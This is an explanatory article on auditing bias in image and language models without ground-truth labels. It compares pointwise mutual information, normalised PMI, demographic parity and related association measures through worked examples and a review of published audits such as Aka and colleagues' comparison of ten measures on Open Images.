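# Measuring bias in language models without ground-truth labels, using pointwise mutual information and generative models

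## What can be measured when nothing is labelled

Measuring bias in a machine learning model means comparing how it treats different groups of people, such as women and men or members of different religions. Most established measures check the model's outputs against correct answers, separately for each group. This requires the correct answer in every case and the group each person belongs to, but nobody has recorded either for much of what models now produce. Two families of methods do not need correct answers. Counting methods measure how often a model's outputs occur together with signs of gender, race or religion, and usually express the result as pointwise mutual information (PMI). Generative methods fit a probability model of how the outputs arise, given a group.

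Suppose a company runs an image-tagging model over a million photographs, and the model attaches tags such as "bicycle", "smile" or "woman". Nobody has checked the tags or recorded who the photographs show. The company therefore has no ground truth, meaning the correct tags that people would normally supply. The label space is the set of all tags the model can give. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic across which unequal treatment is a concern, in this case gender. A tag's base rate is how often the model gives it overall.

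Real collections are larger. LAION-400M, which developers use to train image models, contains 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web and came without demographic labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found almost 200 million usable pictures of people in it.

Hiring people to supply the missing labels is hard because the number of possible labels has grown so fast. A standard image benchmark had 20 categories in 2008, while researchers now commonly use more than 20,000 (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*). With 20,000 labels, fully checking a million photographs would take 20 billion yes-or-no judgements. Partial checks can skew the ground truth, because annotators may systematically leave out certain valid labels, or a second model may choose which labels they see.

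### What survives without the right answers

The counts below are invented. They cover one tag, "bicycle", and use the model's own tags "woman" and "man" as markers of gender. For simplicity, no photograph has both gender tags.

| Photographs | Tagged "bicycle" | Not tagged "bicycle" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "woman" | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Tagged "man" | 9,000 | 291,000 | 300,000 |
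| Neither | 9,000 | 491,000 | 500,000 |
| All | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the probability of receiving a given label. Here it is 1% (2,000/200,000) minus 3% (9,000/300,000), or −2 percentage points, calculated entirely from figures in the table.

Equality of opportunity needs more. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it with the example of loans: people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. With Ŷ for the model's output, Y for the true outcome and A for the group, the condition is

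P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

For the photographs, this means that the model should find the same share of the actual bicycles in pictures of women as in pictures of men. The table doesn't include the number of actual bicycles. If the model never tags a bicycle where there is none, the same table could come from two different situations. If the pictures of women contain 2,000 bicycles and the pictures of men 9,000, the model has found every one and satisfies the condition. If the pictures of women contain 6,000 instead, it has found only a third of those, but all of the bicycles in the pictures of men. No further analysis of the tags can distinguish the two situations.

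Without labels, demographic parity is often the fairness measure that remains. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of language models that make predictions from tables of data, uses it mainly because it can be measured on an unlabelled test set. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists it among the measures that do not depend on a model's errors. But Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. They also point out that a perfect predictor violates it whenever the true rates differ between groups, as happens in the bicycle example if the model has found every bicycle.

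*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a method that learns from a small labelled subset how outcomes relate to the model's scores and other data, uses that relation to fill in the missing outcomes, and averages the results within each group. How much this helps depends on how accurate the filled-in values are. Without any labelled cases, the method cannot learn the relation.

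### Stand-ins for group membership

An auditor may have the right answers but not people's group memberships, or the reverse. A bank, for example, eventually learns which borrowers repaid but may not know their race. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expects creditors to be fair without collecting an applicant's race, religion or sex, and how European data protection law restricts the collection of similar information. Many people also decline to disclose it, such as when they apply for jobs in fields dominated by the other gender. By contrast, someone auditing a chatbot's stories may know that a character is a woman, but no correct story exists to compare with the chatbot's.

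Even demographic parity requires some marker of group. Researchers have found several substitutes for a person's own statement.

The easiest way to stand in for the sensitive attribute is to use a predicted identity label, such as "woman". Aka and colleagues audited a classifier whose thousands of labels include "man" and "woman", so they needed no data beyond its output. Girrbach and colleagues built a separate labeller. They used three models that read both images and text to judge the perceived gender in a sample of three million cropped pictures. They kept 100,000 of these, mostly with unanimous verdicts, and trained a classifier on them to label the whole collection. They did much the same for race and ethnicity. These labels record how a person appears to a model, and their errors carry over into any gap computed from them.

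A person's name can be used to look up facts about them, such as their gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) took the names and genders of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and had language models generate words to go with each name. Few people other than public figures can be looked up this way.

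An auditor who can choose the model's input can state an identity in the prompt, and so knows the group for certain. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked language models for short stories about characters with a stated identity in 87 locations. But results from such prompts may not reflect how the model treats real users who never mention their gender or religion.

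Finally, the analyst can treat group membership as a latent variable, which is not observed but inferred from the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues include such methods among those for completely missing demographics. It is hard to know what the inferred variable represents. If a procedure splits people into two clusters, the clusters may correspond to gender, age or income.

All of these substitutes use a guess or a design choice in place of recorded data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that proxies and attribute classifiers often introduce bias and legal problems, and proposes a more cautious method for cases where decisions and demographics are in separate datasets. The method finds all the joint distributions that fit the available data, which gives the auditor a range for the unfairness as well as a single estimate.

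### Pointwise mutual information

Once each item carries some marker of group, the auditor can count co-occurrences, the cases in which two labels or words appear in the same image or stretch of text. Raw counts mislead, because common things occur together often by chance. PMI compares the observed frequency with the chance frequency:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and P(x) and P(y) are their base rates. PMI is zero when x and y occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. In the table above, "woman" has a base rate of 0.2 and "bicycle" a base rate of 0.02. If the two tags were independent, they would appear together in 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 photographs. They appear together in 2,000, half as many, so their PMI is the base-2 logarithm of one half, which is −1. For "man" and "bicycle", independence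 predicts 6,000 photographs and the table has 9,000, one and a half times as many, so the PMI is about 0.58. Aka and colleagues call the difference between two such scores the association gap. For "bicycle" the gap is about −1 − 0.58 = −1.58, so the tag is more strongly associated with "man" than with "woman".

The formula comes from the information theorist Robert Fano, who published it in 1961 under the name "mutual information", a term that now usually means the average of PMI over all possible outcomes. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to word associations. Psychologists had measured these by questionnaire, and one influential study asked a few thousand people about only 200 words. Church and Hanks wanted to estimate them for tens of thousands of words by counting how often words appear near each other in newspaper text.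 In 44 million words of Associated Press reports from 1988, "set" appeared 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. By chance, "off" would appear shortly after "set" about six times. It did so 463 times, which gives a PMI of 6.2.

Church and Hanks were interested in dictionaries, but their word counts already included a gender asymmetry. "Man" came before "woman" within a few words 256 times, and "woman" before "man" 56 times. This was one of several asymmetries they described as "ranging from sexism to syntax". They left out every pair that occurred five times or fewer, because their association score becomes unstable when counts are very small.

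Researchers in other fields arrived at the same quantity. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, traces it through data mining and drug safety. In data mining, the ratio without the logarithm is called "interest". In drug safety, regulators compare how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears overall. As in bias auditing, a high score identifies a pair worth investigating but does not establish the cause. Williams also warns that scores tend to rise as events become rarer, which is one reason later researchers normalise PMI.

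In the LAION-400M audit, Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contain crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection. Men's share was 57% higher than expected, and the share of people the classifier categorized as Middle Eastern was 206% higher. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between observed and expected frequency, so an increase of 206%, or about three times the expected frequency, corresponds to a PMI of roughly 1.6.

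Counts like these also help predict how models behave after training on such data. For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues computed the share of women among the matching images that showed only women or only men. A straight-line fit from that share accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in gender association in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, depending on the pictures used to probe it. The figure for the image generator Stable Diffusion was about 64%, although its training data came from a related, larger collection. This is strong evidence that simple co-occurrence carries information about a model's gender associations, though about a third of the variation remains unexplained. The results for race were inconclusive because the social categories co-occurred too rarely with people who were not white.

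### Three meanings of "generative"

The word "generative" has several uses in this field, and a single study may involve more than one of them.

In statistics, a generative model is a probability model of how data arise. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) fits one to the words that describe men and women in 3.5 million digitised books. The model breaks the probability of an observation into three parts: the probability of a noun such as "daughter" or "king", of a positive, negative or neutral sentiment given the noun, and of an adjective or verb given both. The sentiment is a latent variable because the books have no sentiment labels. Analysts use such a model for its estimated probabilities, not to produce readable text. A simplified version ranks words in the same order as PMI, so the counting and generative approaches are closely related.

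"Generative" can also describe a language model used as an analyst. An auditor can give the model a set of outputs and ask it to propose biases to test. Pan and colleagues use a model more narrowly. They have the language model Qwen3-32B extract each character's traits from the stories, and they use a frequency score and a significance test to find the traits that differ between groups.

The audited model is also generative, in the everyday sense that it produces text or images. Models in this role generated the stories in the study by Pan and colleagues. The study of politicians combines this sense with the statistical one, since the researchers had language models generate words for each name and then fitted a probability model to those words. When a paper reports a "generative approach to bias", it helps to check which use of the term applies, because the errors differ. A fitted probability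 model can rest on wrong assumptions, and a language model acting as analyst can add its own biases.

### What "unsupervised" leaves in place

Researchers often call these methods unsupervised, meaning that nobody labelled the individual cases. People still make several choices that shape the result.

Even without ground-truth labels, someone has to name the identities. Aka and colleagues chose "man" and "woman" partly because those labels were abundant in their data. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, despite its title, relies on a list of gendered nouns and a sentiment lexicon, a dictionary that rates words as positive, negative or neutral. The lexicon is there to make sure that the latent variable corresponds to sentiment. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* adopts this design and calls the lexicon's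 ratings "ground-truth", although they are right answers only about words, not about politicians.

Researchers also decide which associations count. The crime result for LAION-400M depends on a list of 63 crime-related words that Girrbach and colleagues expanded from earlier work. In another part of the audit, they ran a more open-ended search using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn recurring features from unlabelled data. They trained these on machine-written captions and computed PMI between identities and topics. But the topics still came from a list, and the researchers condensed the 20 strongest for each identity into five keywords by hand.

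Some associations are true by definition. "Pregnant" and "female" both go with women far more often than with men, so PMI gives them high scores, but they are little use for measuring stereotypes. A separate filter has to remove them. Pan and colleagues ask Qwen3-32B whether a trait belongs exclusively to one identity and drop the trait if the answer is yes. They tested this filter on 100 traits they labelled by hand, and the model's answers matched 98% of the labels.

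## What pointwise mutual information and its normalised form compute

An auditor who ranks labels by association gap must choose a measure of association, and different measures can rank different labels first. Much of this disagreement follows from the formulas alone. Below, x₁ and x₂ are two identity labels, such as "woman" and "man", and y is any other label. Logarithms are natural from here on, as in the work of Aka and colleagues. A score in base 2 is 1.44 times as large.

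### The PMI gap compares two rates

For PMI, the association gap (the "PMI gap" below) is

G = ln [ p(x₁, y) / (p(x₁) p(y)) ] − ln [ p(x₂, y) / (p(x₂) p(y)) ]

Subtracting two logarithms is the same as dividing the quantities inside them, so the label's base rate p(y) cancels. What remains of the first fraction is p(x₁, y)/p(x₁), the probability of y among items that carry x₁. The same holds for x₂, which leaves

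G = ln [ p(y | x₁) / p(y | x₂) ].

In the bicycle example, the two rates are 1% and 3%, so the gap is ln(1/3), or −1.10. This is the earlier figure of −1.58 converted from base 2 to the natural logarithm. The 500,000 photographs with neither gender tag do not affect the gap.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, derive the same result for words and use it to explain scores in ordinary language. In a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia, the PMI gap for "nurse" between female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and male words was about 1.32. Since e^1.32 is about 3.73, "nurse" was about 3.73 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. They also show that the gap is close to the logarithm of an odds ratio when the label is rare in both groups, which lets them calculate a confidence interval. For "bicycle",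 the log odds ratio is −1.12 and the PMI gap is −1.10.

Without subtracting another score, a single PMI score depends on base rates. Williams shows this by holding the odds ratio between two events at 16 while making both events rarer. As their base rates fall from 0.5 to 0.001, PMI in base 2 rises from 0.68 to 3.96. The subtraction removes the label's base rate from the formula, but a rate estimated from a handful of photographs is still a poor estimate.

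### Squared PMI and the log-likelihood ratio

Aka and colleagues also tested two close relatives of PMI. Squared PMI squares the joint probability:

PMI²(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Squared PMI is ordinary PMI plus ln p(x, y), which is more negative for rarer pairs. Researchers introduced it to stop rare pairs from dominating a ranking. Role and Nadif give an example from the French Wikipedia in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*. The words for "basidiomycota" (a division of fungi) and "mushroom" have a PMI of 13.66 in base 2, and those for "song" and "single" have 10.61. The song pair is about nine times as frequent, and it ranks higher under squared PMI, with −0.94 against −1.05.

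The correction doesn't survive in an association gap. Because p(x, y) equals p(y | x) p(x), the gap in squared PMI works out as

2G + ln [ p(x₁) / p(x₂) ].

Both scores in the gap belong to the same label, so the gap does not penalise rare labels. Cubing the joint probability does not change the order either, because the gap becomes 3G plus twice the same constant. But cubing changes the order a great deal when words are ranked by their association with a single word. Role and Nadif found that the words most associated with "football" were "midfielder" and "midfielders" under PMI, but "league" and "clubs" under the cubed version.

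The other relative is what Aka and colleagues call the log-likelihood ratio. It starts from the label and takes the logarithm of the share of its items that carry the identity, ln p(x | y). Its gap is

ln [ p(x₁ | y) / p(x₂ | y) ] = G + ln [ p(x₁) / p(x₂) ].

The added term depends only on how common the two identity labels are, so it is the same for every y. Both gaps are therefore increasing linear functions of G, so all three measures rank the labels in the same order, from most female to most male.

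They differ on which labels are neutral. In the photograph collection, 200,000 pictures have the tag "woman" and 300,000 have "man", so the constant is ln(2/3), or −0.41. The table adds two invented tags to the bicycle example.

| Tag | With "woman" | With "man" | PMI gap | Squared PMI gap | Log-likelihood ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate in both groups | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
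| Same number in both groups | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| "Bicycle" | 2,000 | 9,000 | −1.10 | −2.60 | −1.50 |

The PMI gap is zero when the two groups receive a label at the same rate, which is demographic parity. The log-likelihood ratio gap is zero when they receive it the same number of times, so a label applied at equal rates appears associated with men if the collection has more pictures of men. The squared PMI gap is zero between these two points, when the rate for women is about 1.22 times the rate for men. The position of the zero matters to an auditor who flags labels by the sign of the gap, or who sorts them by its absolute size to find the strongest associations in either direction.

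The name "log-likelihood ratio" can mislead because linguists usually use it for a different statistic, which Ted Dunning proposed in 1993. IDS Mannheim, a research institute for the German language, gives the formula as 2 Σ O ln(O/E), where O is the observed count in each cell of a two-by-two table and E is the count that independence predicts. Bouma (2010), in *Collocation Extraction beyond the Independence Assumption*, notes that this equals mutual information, or average PMI, up to a constant factor. Dunning's statistic grows with the amount of data and is never negative, so it measures the evidence that an association exists, not its direction.

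### Normalised PMI

PMI has no fixed upper limit. If two labels occur only together, then p(x), p(y) and p(x, y) are all equal and PMI comes to −ln p(x, y), which is larger the rarer they are. The linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed in 2009 to divide by this maximum:

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / [ −ln p(x, y) ]

nPMI is 1 when the labels occur only together and 0 when they are independent. It approaches −1 as their joint probability approaches zero while the base rates stay fixed. When the joint probability is exactly zero, the formula is undefined, and analysts use −1 by convention. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the result because it cancels.

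The minus sign is needed because the logarithm of a probability is negative. Without it, a pair that occurs together more often than chance predicts would get a negative score. The appendix of Aka and colleagues omits the sign, but their results appear to follow Bouma's version, since "mascara" is near the top of their list for "woman" under both PMI and nPMI.

With Bouma's sign, a little algebra gives the nPMI gap as

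[ ln p(x₁) + ln p(y) ] / ln p(x₁, y) − [ ln p(x₂) + ln p(y) ] / ln p(x₂, y).

The two fractions have different denominators, so the label's base rate no longer cancels. The nPMI gap can therefore differ from zero even when both groups receive a label at the same rate. Suppose the model tags 10% of the women's photographs and 10% of the men's with "smile", and no others, and that the tag is twice as common in each group as in the whole collection. If the collection has more pictures of men, "man" and "smile" have the higher joint probability and so the smaller divisor. Their nPMI is 0.20, against 0.18 for "woman" and "smile". The small gap of −0.02 comes from the groups' different sizes, not from any difference in how the model tags them.

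Aka and colleagues also tested a variant that divides by the label's base rate, or more exactly by −ln p(y). Both scores then have the same divisor, and the gap is simply

G / [ −ln p(y) ].

This gap is zero exactly when the PMI gap is zero. The variant also has a maximum of 1 but no lower limit, so a label that almost never occurs with an identity can score far below −1.

All these scores measure departures from independence, and Bouma (2010) questioned whether independence is the right baseline. For example, "beige cloth" has a high PMI and "beige thought" does not, but only because colours go with visible things. Bouma replaced the independence assumption with a model in which each word belongs, with some probability, to hidden classes, and the classes determine which words are likely to follow. With a single class, the score is exactly PMI, so PMI is the simplest case in a family of scores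 based on latent-variable models. Bouma tested how well the scores ranked genuine fixed phrases above other candidates, and found that adding classes did not always help. With 16 classes, average precision on German adjective–noun pairs rose from 45.6% to 48.3% under the strictest definition of a fixed phrase, but on figurative combinations of a prepositional phrase and a verb it fell from 7.5% to 5.6%.

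### When normalisation holds back rare labels

Consider a label that the model gives only to photographs tagged "woman". Its joint probability with "woman" equals its own base rate p(y), so its PMI is −ln p(x), however rare the label is. Dividing by −ln p(y) gives

nPMI = ln p(x) / ln p(y).

If y is no more common than x, no label with this base rate can score higher with x. The table shows these maximum scores for a collection of 1,000,000 photographs, 100,000 of them tagged "woman".

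| Uses of the label | Highest possible PMI with "woman" | Highest possible nPMI with "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 50,000 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

A label that occurs only once, in a picture of a woman, has the highest PMI that any label can have with "woman". To get a high nPMI, a label also has to be frequent. For example, a label that occurs with "woman" three times as often as chance predicts has an nPMI of 0.26 if it is used 50,000 times, but only 0.09 if it is used 20 times.

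This protection depends on the identity label being common. If only 100 photographs had the identity label, another label used 20 times, always in those photographs, would score 0.85 instead of 0.21. If two features each occur only once in the collection, in the same item, then p(x), p(y) and p(x, y) are all one in a million, and nPMI is 1, its maximum. An auditor who looks for associations with a small religious group, or between thousands of rare features, can therefore run into the problem that normalisation was supposed to solve.

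When Kelcey (2011), in *collocations in wikipedia, part 2*, ranked pairs of adjacent words in Wikipedia by PMI, the top 250,000 tied. Each pair, such as "Bruail Brueil", occurred once, and its words occurred nowhere else. Normalising would leave them tied at the top, each with a score of 1. Role and Nadif compared rankings of 70,922 word pairs from the French Wikipedia and found that nPMI only slightly reduced PMI's bias towards rare pairs. In their example, the mushroom pair still scored higher than the song pair, by 0.92 to 0.91. This is probably because both words in a pair can be rare, whereas an audit for gender bias usually compares a rare label with a very common one.

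Normalisation also fails when a label never occurs with one of the two identities. Suppose a label occurs once, with "woman", and never with "man". The PMI gap is then infinite. The nPMI gap is finite but still very large, at 1.17 (0.17 for "woman" minus the conventional −1 for "man"). An auditor has to exclude such labels or add a small amount to every count before calculating the scores.

### A rare label and a common one

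An invented example shows how the measures can disagree when no count is zero. A collection has 1,000,000 photographs, of which 100,000 have the tag "woman" and a different 100,000 have the tag "man". The model uses label A 20 times, 9 of them with "woman" and 1 with "man". It uses label B 50,000 times, 15,000 of them with "woman" and 5,000 with "man".

For label A, the rates are 9 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the PMI gap is ln 9, or 2.20. For label B, they are 15% and 5%, and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10.

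The nPMI gap takes one more step. Independence predicts that A will occur with each gender tag twice. It occurs with "woman" 4.5 times as often as that, and with "man" half as often:

- A with "woman": ln 4.5 / (−ln 0.000009) = 1.50 / 11.62 = 0.13
- A with "man": ln 0.5 / (−ln 0.000001) = −0.69 / 13.82 = −0.05

The gap for A is therefore 0.18. If label B were independent of the tags, it would occur in 5,000 photographs with each. It occurs with "woman" three times as often as that, which gives 1.10/4.20, or 0.26. It occurs with "man" in exactly 5,000 photographs, which gives 0. The gap for B is 0.26.

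The demographic parity gap uses the same two rates as the PMI gap but subtracts one from the other instead of dividing. The result is 0.00009 − 0.00001 = 0.00008 for A and 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 for B.

| Gap between "woman" and "man" | Label A (20 uses) | Label B (50,000 uses) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 2.20 | 1.10 | A |
| Squared PMI | 4.39 | 2.20 | A |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 2.20 | 1.10 | A |
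| nPMI | 0.18 | 0.26 | B |
| nPMI, base-rate variant | 0.20 | 0.37 | B |
| Demographic parity | 0.00008 | 0.10 | B |

The two gender tags are equally common here, so the constant in the squared PMI and log-likelihood ratio gaps is zero.

A rare label can never have a large parity gap. Even if all 20 uses of A were with "woman", the gap would be only 0.0002. PMI has the opposite weakness, because the PMI gap for A depends heavily on one picture of a man. A second such picture would reduce that gap from 2.20 to 1.50, but one more picture of a man would not visibly change the gap for B.

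nPMI is a compromise between the two, and the example shows how much weight it gives to frequency. Suppose that A became more common while 45% of its uses stayed with "woman" and 5% with "man". Its PMI gap would remain at 2.20. Its nPMI gap would overtake B's at about 900 uses, whereas its parity gap would not catch up until 25,000. Nothing in the mathematics makes 900 the right threshold. It follows from dividing by a logarithm, which Bouma chose to give the score a fixed maximum.

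The better ranking depends on the purpose of the audit. If the model gave label B to women's photographs at the men's rate, 10,000 fewer of them would have it. For label A, the difference would be eight photographs. An auditor concerned with how many people a bias affects would start with B. But if A were an insult, its ninefold ratio might matter more than its rarity, and a ranking by parity gap would place it too low. The PMI gap is also easier to explain because it converts into "nine times as likely", whereas an nPMI gap of 0.18 does not correspond to any particular ratio of rates.

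## A classifier with nearly 20,000 labels: ten association measures compared

The formulas show that association measures can rank a rare label and a common one differently. How much the rankings differ in a real audit depends on the labels the model produces. Aka and colleagues, who described how to measure bias from a classifier's predictions alone, compared ten measures on nearly 20,000 labels. They found that two reasonable measures can give almost entirely different lists of the most gendered labels.

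### How the comparison worked

The study used Open Images, a public Google collection of about nine million photographs. The labels include objects such as "cat" and "tree", actions such as "blowing out candles", and attributes such as "smiling". Google Research's *Announcing Open Images V4 and the ECCV 2018 Open Images Challenge* (2018) reports 30.1 million human-verified labels in 19,794 categories. This is about three per photograph, so for almost every combination of photograph and label, nobody has recorded whether the label is right.

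Aka and colleagues therefore worked with the predicted labels that Google had published with the photographs. Google describes the model behind them as similar to its Cloud Vision service and warns that the labels have "a substantial false positive rate". Aka and colleagues call the labels machine-generated in one passage but describe a process that combines machine predictions with human verification in another, so it isn't entirely clear what the audit covered. If the data included human corrections, the results reflect Google's whole labelling process and not just the classifier.

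"Man" and "woman" were among the predicted labels, so any errors in predicted gender carry over into the results. For every other label, the researchers counted the photographs that had it, and how many of those also had "man" or "woman". They used these counts to calculate each label's association gap under every measure, then sorted the labels by gap. With more than two identities, an analyst can compare every pair, or subtract the average score of the other identities from the score of one.

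The same procedure works for outputs other than photo tags, because the measures require only a record of whether each item contains x and whether it contains y. Aka and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on text, where a "bag of words" is a document reduced to the words in it, without their order. An analyst can likewise treat each of a chatbot's stories as a set of words or character traits. This discards a lot of information, since "the woman repaired the man's bicycle" and "the man repaired the woman's bicycle" contain the same words. The analyst also has to decide whether to count co-occurrences within a sentence, a paragraph or a whole story.

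Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, applies the method to text in *npmi.py*. The code cites Aka and colleagues and computes nPMI for words that share a sentence, but it appears to calculate the divisor incorrectly. The divisor should come from the joint probability of the two words, which is the probability of the other word given the identity word, multiplied by the base rate of the identity word. The code multiplies by the base rate of the other word instead. For words rarer than the identity word, this makes the divisor too large and pushes the score towards zero.

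### Four more measures

Six of the ten measures are already familiar: demographic parity, PMI, squared PMI, the log-likelihood ratio, nPMI and its base-rate variant. The Jaccard index takes the photographs that have at least one of two labels and gives the share that have both:

J(x, y) = p(x, y) / [ p(x) + p(y) − p(x, y) ]

A rare label can't have a high Jaccard index with a common one. The classifier gave the label "woman" to 270,748 photographs and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle, to 140. Even if all 140 also had the label "woman", the index for the pair would be only 0.0005. For "Long Hair", which has 56,832 photographs, the maximum index with "woman" is 0.21.

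The Sørensen–Dice coefficient is similar but divides the joint probability by the sum of the two base rates. Aka and colleagues leave out the usual multiplication by two, which does not affect the ranking.

Their t-test score compares the observed joint probability with the one that independence predicts, and divides by the square root of the prediction:

t(x, y) = [ p(x, y) − p(x) p(y) ] / √[ p(x) p(y) ]

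The last measure is Kendall's rank correlation (τ_b). For two yes-or-no labels, the standard version equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. It compares photographs in pairs and counts a pair as agreement when one photograph has both labels and the other has neither. The formula in the appendix to Aka and colleagues' paper instead counts a pair as agreement when both photographs have both labels, or both have neither. Under that formula, independent labels do not generally score zero, so the results for τ_b may not hold for the standard measure.

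### Which labels came first

Aka and colleagues took the 100 labels with the largest gaps under each measure and checked how common they were. The table shows how many photographs had each label.

| Measure | Rarest label in top 100 | Most common label in top 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, squared PMI, log-likelihood ratio | 15 | 10,551 | 1,021 |
| nPMI | 34 | 270,748 | 13,869 |
| nPMI, base-rate variant | 35 | 562,445 | 23,156 |
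| t-test | 960 | 562,445 | Not reported |
| Sørensen–Dice | 2,906 | 562,445 | 67,648 |
| Jaccard | 4,158 | 562,445 | 70,403 |
| Kendall's τ_b | 6,104 | 785,045 | 134,077 |
| Demographic parity | 6,104 | 785,045 | 154,961 |

PMI, squared PMI and the log-likelihood ratio had the same top 100 labels, and more than 99% of label pairs were in the same order under all three. Their formulas imply identical rankings, so the few differences probably come from ties or rounding, and the agreement is not independent support for any of the three measures.

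Demographic parity, Jaccard and Sørensen–Dice shared about 70% of their top 100 labels. Among the shared labels, about 95% of pairs were in the same order. This agreement is more informative because the measures' formulas do not require identical rankings.

Squared PMI and Sørensen–Dice shared only seven of their top 100 labels. That is more than chance would produce, since two lists of 100 drawn at random from 20,000 labels would share fewer than one on average. But an auditor who read only one list would miss 93 of the labels on the other. Given the ranges in the table, only labels with between 6,104 and 10,551 photographs could appear in the top 100 for both PMI and demographic parity, which limits how far those two measures can agree.

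Aka and colleagues also published the 15 labels most skewed towards "woman" under three of the measures. The next table gives the first five in each list, with the number of photographs in brackets. It leaves out gender labels such as "girl", labels whose names are missing, and three labels whose counts differ between the original columns.

| Demographic parity | PMI | nPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty (562,445) | Dido Flip (140) | Dido Flip (140) |
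| Long Hair (56,832) | Treggings (126) | Eye Liner (3,144) |
| Happiness (117,562) | Mascara (539) | Long Hair (56,832) |
| Hairstyle (145,151) | Lace Wig (70) | Mascara (539) |
| Smile (144,694) | Eyelash Extension (1,167) | Lipstick (8,688) |

The lists would lead an auditor to different concerns. The demographic parity list includes "Beauty", "Happiness" and "Smile", broad descriptions that could reflect a stereotype about women and that apply to hundreds of thousands of photographs. The PMI list consists mostly of clothing, cosmetics and hairstyles that appear in few photographs. The nPMI list contains both kinds of label but is closer to PMI's, with which it shares at least seven of its top 15 labels. "Long Hair" is the only named label it shares with demographic parity, and the only one of its 15 with more than 11,000 photographs.

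Aka and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that PMI favours rare labels, since a label's base rate cancels out of the PMI gap. They attribute this to noise, because a single photograph can determine a rare label's ratio. PMI's top 100 does include at least one label that occurs with "man" only once. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because rare labels are often narrower than common ones, and narrow categories may really be more gendered. "Eyelash Extension" is probably more specific to women than "Fashion" is, however many photographs a researcher collects. The published counts do not separate these two explanations.

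### An artificial label

In another experiment, Aka and colleagues added a made-up label to the real ones and tracked how its rank changed as they altered its counts. In one version, the label started with 500 photographs, 250 with each gender, and they raised and lowered its total count. They then repeated the test with labels of very different sizes, keeping the ratio between the two genders constant.

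They wanted to know whether the behaviour predicted by the formulas would appear in real rankings. A label's score can change without affecting its rank if few other labels have similar scores. The predictions came from partial derivatives, which give the change in a gap when one probability changes and the others stay fixed. For PMI and demographic parity, the derivative with respect to the label's base rate p(y) is zero. For nPMI it is

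[ 1 / ln p(x₁, y) − 1 / ln p(x₂, y) ] / p(y).

This is zero only if the label occurs equally often with both identities. Photographs with neither gender tag can therefore change the nPMI gap. In the earlier invented example, the model gave label B to 50,000 of a million photographs. Suppose it also gives B to 50,000 landscapes with nobody in them. The PMI gap stays at 1.10, but the nPMI gap falls from 0.26 to 0.23, even though the model labels pictures of women and men exactly as before.

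In this dataset, the artificial label's rank moved roughly as the derivatives predicted. For example, when the label always occurred with one gender, slightly increasing its count changed its rank more under the base-rate variant of nPMI than under PMI. The experiment doesn't show which ranking is best, because the artificial label had no true level of bias to check the measures against.

### The alternative of frequency bands

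Aka and colleagues argue against a simpler way of dealing with rare labels, which is to sort all labels into bands by frequency and compare them only within each band. First, a company that refused to release a model if any label's gap exceeded a threshold would need a threshold for each band, and choosing even one is hard. Second, they regard bands as a crude form of normalisation, with sudden jumps at the boundaries. If a boundary were at 1,000 photographs, labels with 999 and 1,001 would face different standards.

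The objection to sudden jumps is fair. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because nPMI also trades off gap size against label frequency, using a formula the auditor cannot adjust. Bands make this trade-off visible, and the auditor can still use the PMI gap within each band.

A minimum count would be simpler still, because it needs only one cut-off. An auditor could exclude labels that have too few photographs with either gender, as Church and Hanks did with rare word pairs. This addresses the noise that Aka and colleagues blame for PMI's results. It would also exclude labels that never occur with one gender, so the auditor would have to list those separately. The comparison of ten measures did not include PMI with a minimum count, so it is unclear how much of nPMI's advantage would remain.

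### The TensorBoard tool

Aka and colleagues released their method as a plugin for TensorBoard, a web interface that developers use to follow a model's training. The plugin shows the nPMI gap for each label, along with the underlying counts and probabilities. Developers can compare two or more identities, switch between models or datasets, filter and flag labels, and download the results. The counts let a developer see when a large gap depends on very few photographs.

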